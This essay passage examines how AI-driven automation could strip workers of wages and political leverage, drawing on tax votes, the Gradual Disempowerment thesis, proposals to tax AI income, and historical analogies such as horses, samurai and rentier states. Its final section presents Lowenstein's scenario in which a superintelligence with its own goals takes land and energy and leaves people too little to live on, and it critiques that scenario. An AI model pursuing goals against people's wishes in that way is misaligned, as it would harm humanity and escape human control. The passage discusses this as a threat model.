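People could buy capital before their wages disappeared. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in twelve industrialised economies, a technology that lowered labour's share of income would raise wages, which in the best case would give workers more to invest. But someone who earns $13,800 a year and invests a tenth of it at a 5% return would have about $46,000 after twenty years, which would pay $2,300 a year at the same return. People with low pay can't save enough to replace their wages,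 so most of their capital would have to come from a political decision.

### What voters have done so far

Brynjolfsson and McAfee give the Alaska Permanent Fund as an example of such a decision. Alaskans voted two to one in 1976 to invest part of the state's oil revenue, and the fund now pays every eligible resident a yearly dividend, which was $1,884 in 2014. The vote was fairly easy to win because Alaskans were dividing up new public money, whereas the profits from AI mostly belong to somebody already.

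Californians rejected Proposition 40 in November 2026, as ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026) reports. The measure would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of the state's billionaires, mainly to pay for healthcare. Opponents raised about ten times as much money as supporters, and Google co-founder Sergey Brin alone gave more than $100 million to a committee fighting the tax.

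Besides money, another obstacle was the fear, shared by the governor and other opponents, that the richest taxpayers would leave. Brin had already started cutting ties with the state. A national tax would be harder to escape. Most Californians also still had wages, so the vote is weak evidence of what people would do without them. Even so, only about half of voters with household incomes under $100,000 supported a tax that none of them would have paid.

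The longer record is more encouraging. Over the past four decades, taxes and transfers reduced income inequality in the United States by a growing amount, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *The Distribution of Household Income, 2022* (2026). But during that time, employers needed most voters' work and the government needed their taxes.

### Whether people keep power when nobody needs their work

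The opposing case centres on this dependence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that states and markets serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. States and firms also need people to work, pay taxes, spend money, serve in the army and mostly obey the law without being forced to. Governments built schools and extended political rights partly because they wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers.

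If AI did the work and generated the tax revenue, elections could continue, but a government would risk much less by ignoring voters. Kulveit and colleagues add that people's economic and political losses would make each other worse. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use some of the profit to lobby for laws that let them replace more, while people without wages have less money to oppose them.

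Revolt might not work as a last resort either. Carvalho (2025) notes in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly to prevent strikes and riots. Employers lose nothing when people whose work nobody needs go on strike. Riots could still do damage, but Carvalho cites research showing that Chinese local governments responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition technology, which helped to suppress it. Police and soldiers can also refuse to act against their own families and neighbours, but if machines did their jobs, a government would no longer face that risk.

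Being needed does not by itself give a group power, though. Farmers needed horses for centuries and gave them feed and shelter but no say in anything. Migrants do most of the private-sector work in several Gulf states but cannot vote, while those states look after their citizens, whose work matters less. Workers in Europe gained power because they could strike together and make demands. Kulveit and colleagues are therefore most convincing about bargaining power, which people would lose along with their jobs. It is less clear how quickly people would then lose rights they already had.

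According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), scenarios of this kind also assume that AI progress continues without interruption. If progress stalled while employers still needed people for part of the work, those people would keep some of their leverage.

### Taxing what AI earns

Tom Davidson replied to Kulveit and colleagues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes from 2025. He argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income is capital income and goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, he says, governments can easily tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people.

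Davidson accepts that only a small fraction of people would have much capital income, and he expects economic power to become very concentrated. He mainly disagrees about whether the people at the top would lose control too. His reply for everyone else depends on the tax.

A government must first be able to tax the income. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models the 27 European Union countries. In its main scenario, automation raises value added by 12% but moves income from labour to capital, which these countries tax more lightly. If foreign investors own all the new capital, their income from it escapes European consumption taxes, as well as capital taxes in countries that tax owners where they live. The model assumes full employment, so job losses would probably make the problem worse.

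Carvalho describes an even more awkward case, in which a family owns a car factory. The family now sells the cars and pays for food, cooks and gardeners, and the state taxes it at several points. If the family converts the factory to make robots that grow its food and run its household, there are no transactions to tax. A government could tax the factory or the land instead, but only if it had the political will.

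In the discussion below Davidson's notes, one of the *Gradual Disempowerment* team answered that both property and taxes rely on the state to enforce them, so the state becomes "more load-bearing". Davidson asked why, since property already depends entirely on the state. The answer was that someone who loses their savings today can still work, whereas a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. This is a good answer, because most people today would fall back on wages if the state failed them, and in this scenario they would no longer earn any.

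Some proposals call for action while people still have influence. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, and argues that governments should pass it before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Davidson suggests using AI taxes to give everyone a stake in the stock market, with a law that lets them spend only the returns. A later government would then have to seize people's property to cut them off, which is harder than cancelling a payment.

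To pay each person $20,000 a year at a 4% return, such a stake would have to be worth $500,000. Judging by the figures for the richest 1%, American households own about $173 trillion in total, or roughly $500,000 a person. So the plan would take either everything households own today or an AI boom that created as much wealth again. It would also need a government that stayed accountable to voters for the decades this might take.

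### People who already live without earning

Pensioners are the most hopeful comparison. They earn little or nothing, but governments keep paying them, partly because they vote. They don't have to vote for redistribution to keep getting paid. About 7 in 10 Californian voters aged 65 and over opposed the billionaire tax, while most voters under 30 supported it.

But pensioners paid in while they were working, and the workers who now support them expect the same support in old age. People who had never had a job could not cite past contributions, and the owners of the machines would not expect to need the same help one day. Pensions show that people can keep political power after they stop earning, as long as most people earn for much of their lives.

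Citizens of oil-rich countries are a closer comparison in one respect, because the money comes from oil rather than their work. Political scientists call a country that lives mainly on such income a rentier state. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who pay no tax take less part in politics, and that rulers can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

*Resolving the automation paradox* offers Norway as a counterexample, a democracy whose oil fund plausibly benefits most of its citizens. Norway was a democracy with broad taxes long before it found oil, so today's rich democracies might also do well if AI profits replaced wages. But most Norwegians still work and pay tax. Venezuela was also a democracy for decades while it lived on oil, but its democracy did not last.

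The samurai, whom Carvalho mentions only in a footnote, are a closer match than they first appear. They were Japan's hereditary warriors, and many lived on stipends from their lords and later from the state. Conscripts with modern rifles made their skill with swords useless. In 1876 the government replaced their stipends with bonds that paid most of them less, and the next year a largely conscript army defeated their biggest revolt. They lost their stipends despite having weapons, status and a long-established claim to an income. But educated samurai could still become officials, teachers and businessmen, because Japan needed people for those jobs.

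Carvalho considers colonised peoples the closest precedent. Colonial governments took their land and often their children, and attacked their rituals, hunting and political institutions. Many communities could no longer support themselves in the old ways and struggled to join the new economy.

He fears that AI could damage people's abilities in a similar way. If an AI system beats 85% of programmers instead of half, fewer students will learn programming. The same system might then beat 95% of the next group without having improved. Horse breeders made a similar calculation when they stopped raising colts after prices fell.

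The comparison is also a warning about property. Indigenous peoples in North America and Australia had land, and settlers mostly wanted the land more than their labour. Once the settlers' governments decided whose claims to enforce, having been there first gave little protection. The comparison fits badly in other ways, because these peoples suffered invasion, killing and new diseases, and for a long time most of them could not vote in the states that ruled them. Citizens of a democracy would start from a much stronger position, and Carvalho describes his scenario as an unlikely extreme.

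Kulveit and colleagues use a milder version of the comparison. Many Indigenous cultures in North America now produce more elaborate art and are better connected with one another than ever, yet they have little influence over the countries around them. This version seems a better guide to a future in which most people live comfortably on transfers but decide very little.

### Whose loss counts

Horses' owners decided how many horses there would be and what to do with the surplus. Economists judged the result by its effects on farmers, city workers and shoppers. In the accounts, a horse was livestock, so its death counted at most as a loss to its owner.

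It is hard to say how much the horses lost. A horse that was never born did not suffer from the tractor, and an old horse whose owner kept it in a field may have been better off than before. A healthy horse that went to slaughter lost the rest of its life. Nobody subtracted that loss from the gains, so people who say the economy did well without horses mean that it did well for people.

The consumer argument relies on this way of counting. If output grows after most people stop earning, we can call that a success only if someone else supports them or we leave them out of the count. Output per person would even rise if statisticians counted only people with an income, just as output per horse in Leontief's example rose as farmers sold their horses.

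In the income table, total income stays the same when all of it goes to today's owners, so by that measure nothing is lost. Many economists instead assume that doubling someone's income does about as much good whether the person is rich or poor. On that assumption, using the table's averages, the change is as bad as cutting everyone's income by more than 60%. The top tenth would gain a lot in dollars, but its income would less than double, while the bottom half's income would halve twice. Benefits would soften this if the government kept paying them.

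This is a serious harm under any measure that gives some weight to each person's losses, even if GDP doesn't change. Economists can describe what happened to output after the horses left without deciding how much horses matter, but recommending the same future for people requires a judgment about how much people matter.

### A warning about survival

In the worker argument, AI is like the tractor and people still own the farm, but the historian Matthew Lowenstein compares AI to the farmer. In a working paper on the obsolescence of the horse, which he discussed in an interview for Stanford University's Hoover Institution, he reads the collapse in horse numbers as a warning that people might not survive.

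For nearly 6,000 years, he says, people needed more horses as their technology improved, until engines could do almost everything horses could. People were still fond of horses, but not enough to keep giving up huge areas of land to feed them.

Lowenstein thinks an artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would face the same choice. If it had goals of its own, it would want land and energy to pursue them, and it could leave people too little to live on without disliking them. He argues that comparative advantage would not save people, just as it did not save horses. He also doesn't expect competition between several such systems to help, because competition between farmers only made them buy tractors sooner.

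The argument's weak point is its assumption that AI will have its own goals and be able to act on them against people's wishes. The history of horses doesn't support this, because tractors had no goals and people made the decisions both before and after they arrived. Unlike horses, which had no part in designing the machines that replaced them, people can still decide what AI to build and how much control to give it. Lowenstein advises considering a dramatic slowdown or a halt in work on the most advanced systems.

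The history does support Davidson's point about affection. He expects that keeping everyone alive would be very cheap for a much richer economy, and he is probably right about the cost. But horses were cheap to keep too, since their feed had never been a large part of national income. By 1960 Americans were far richer than in 1915 and could easily have afforded as many horses, but they preferred to use the land for something else.
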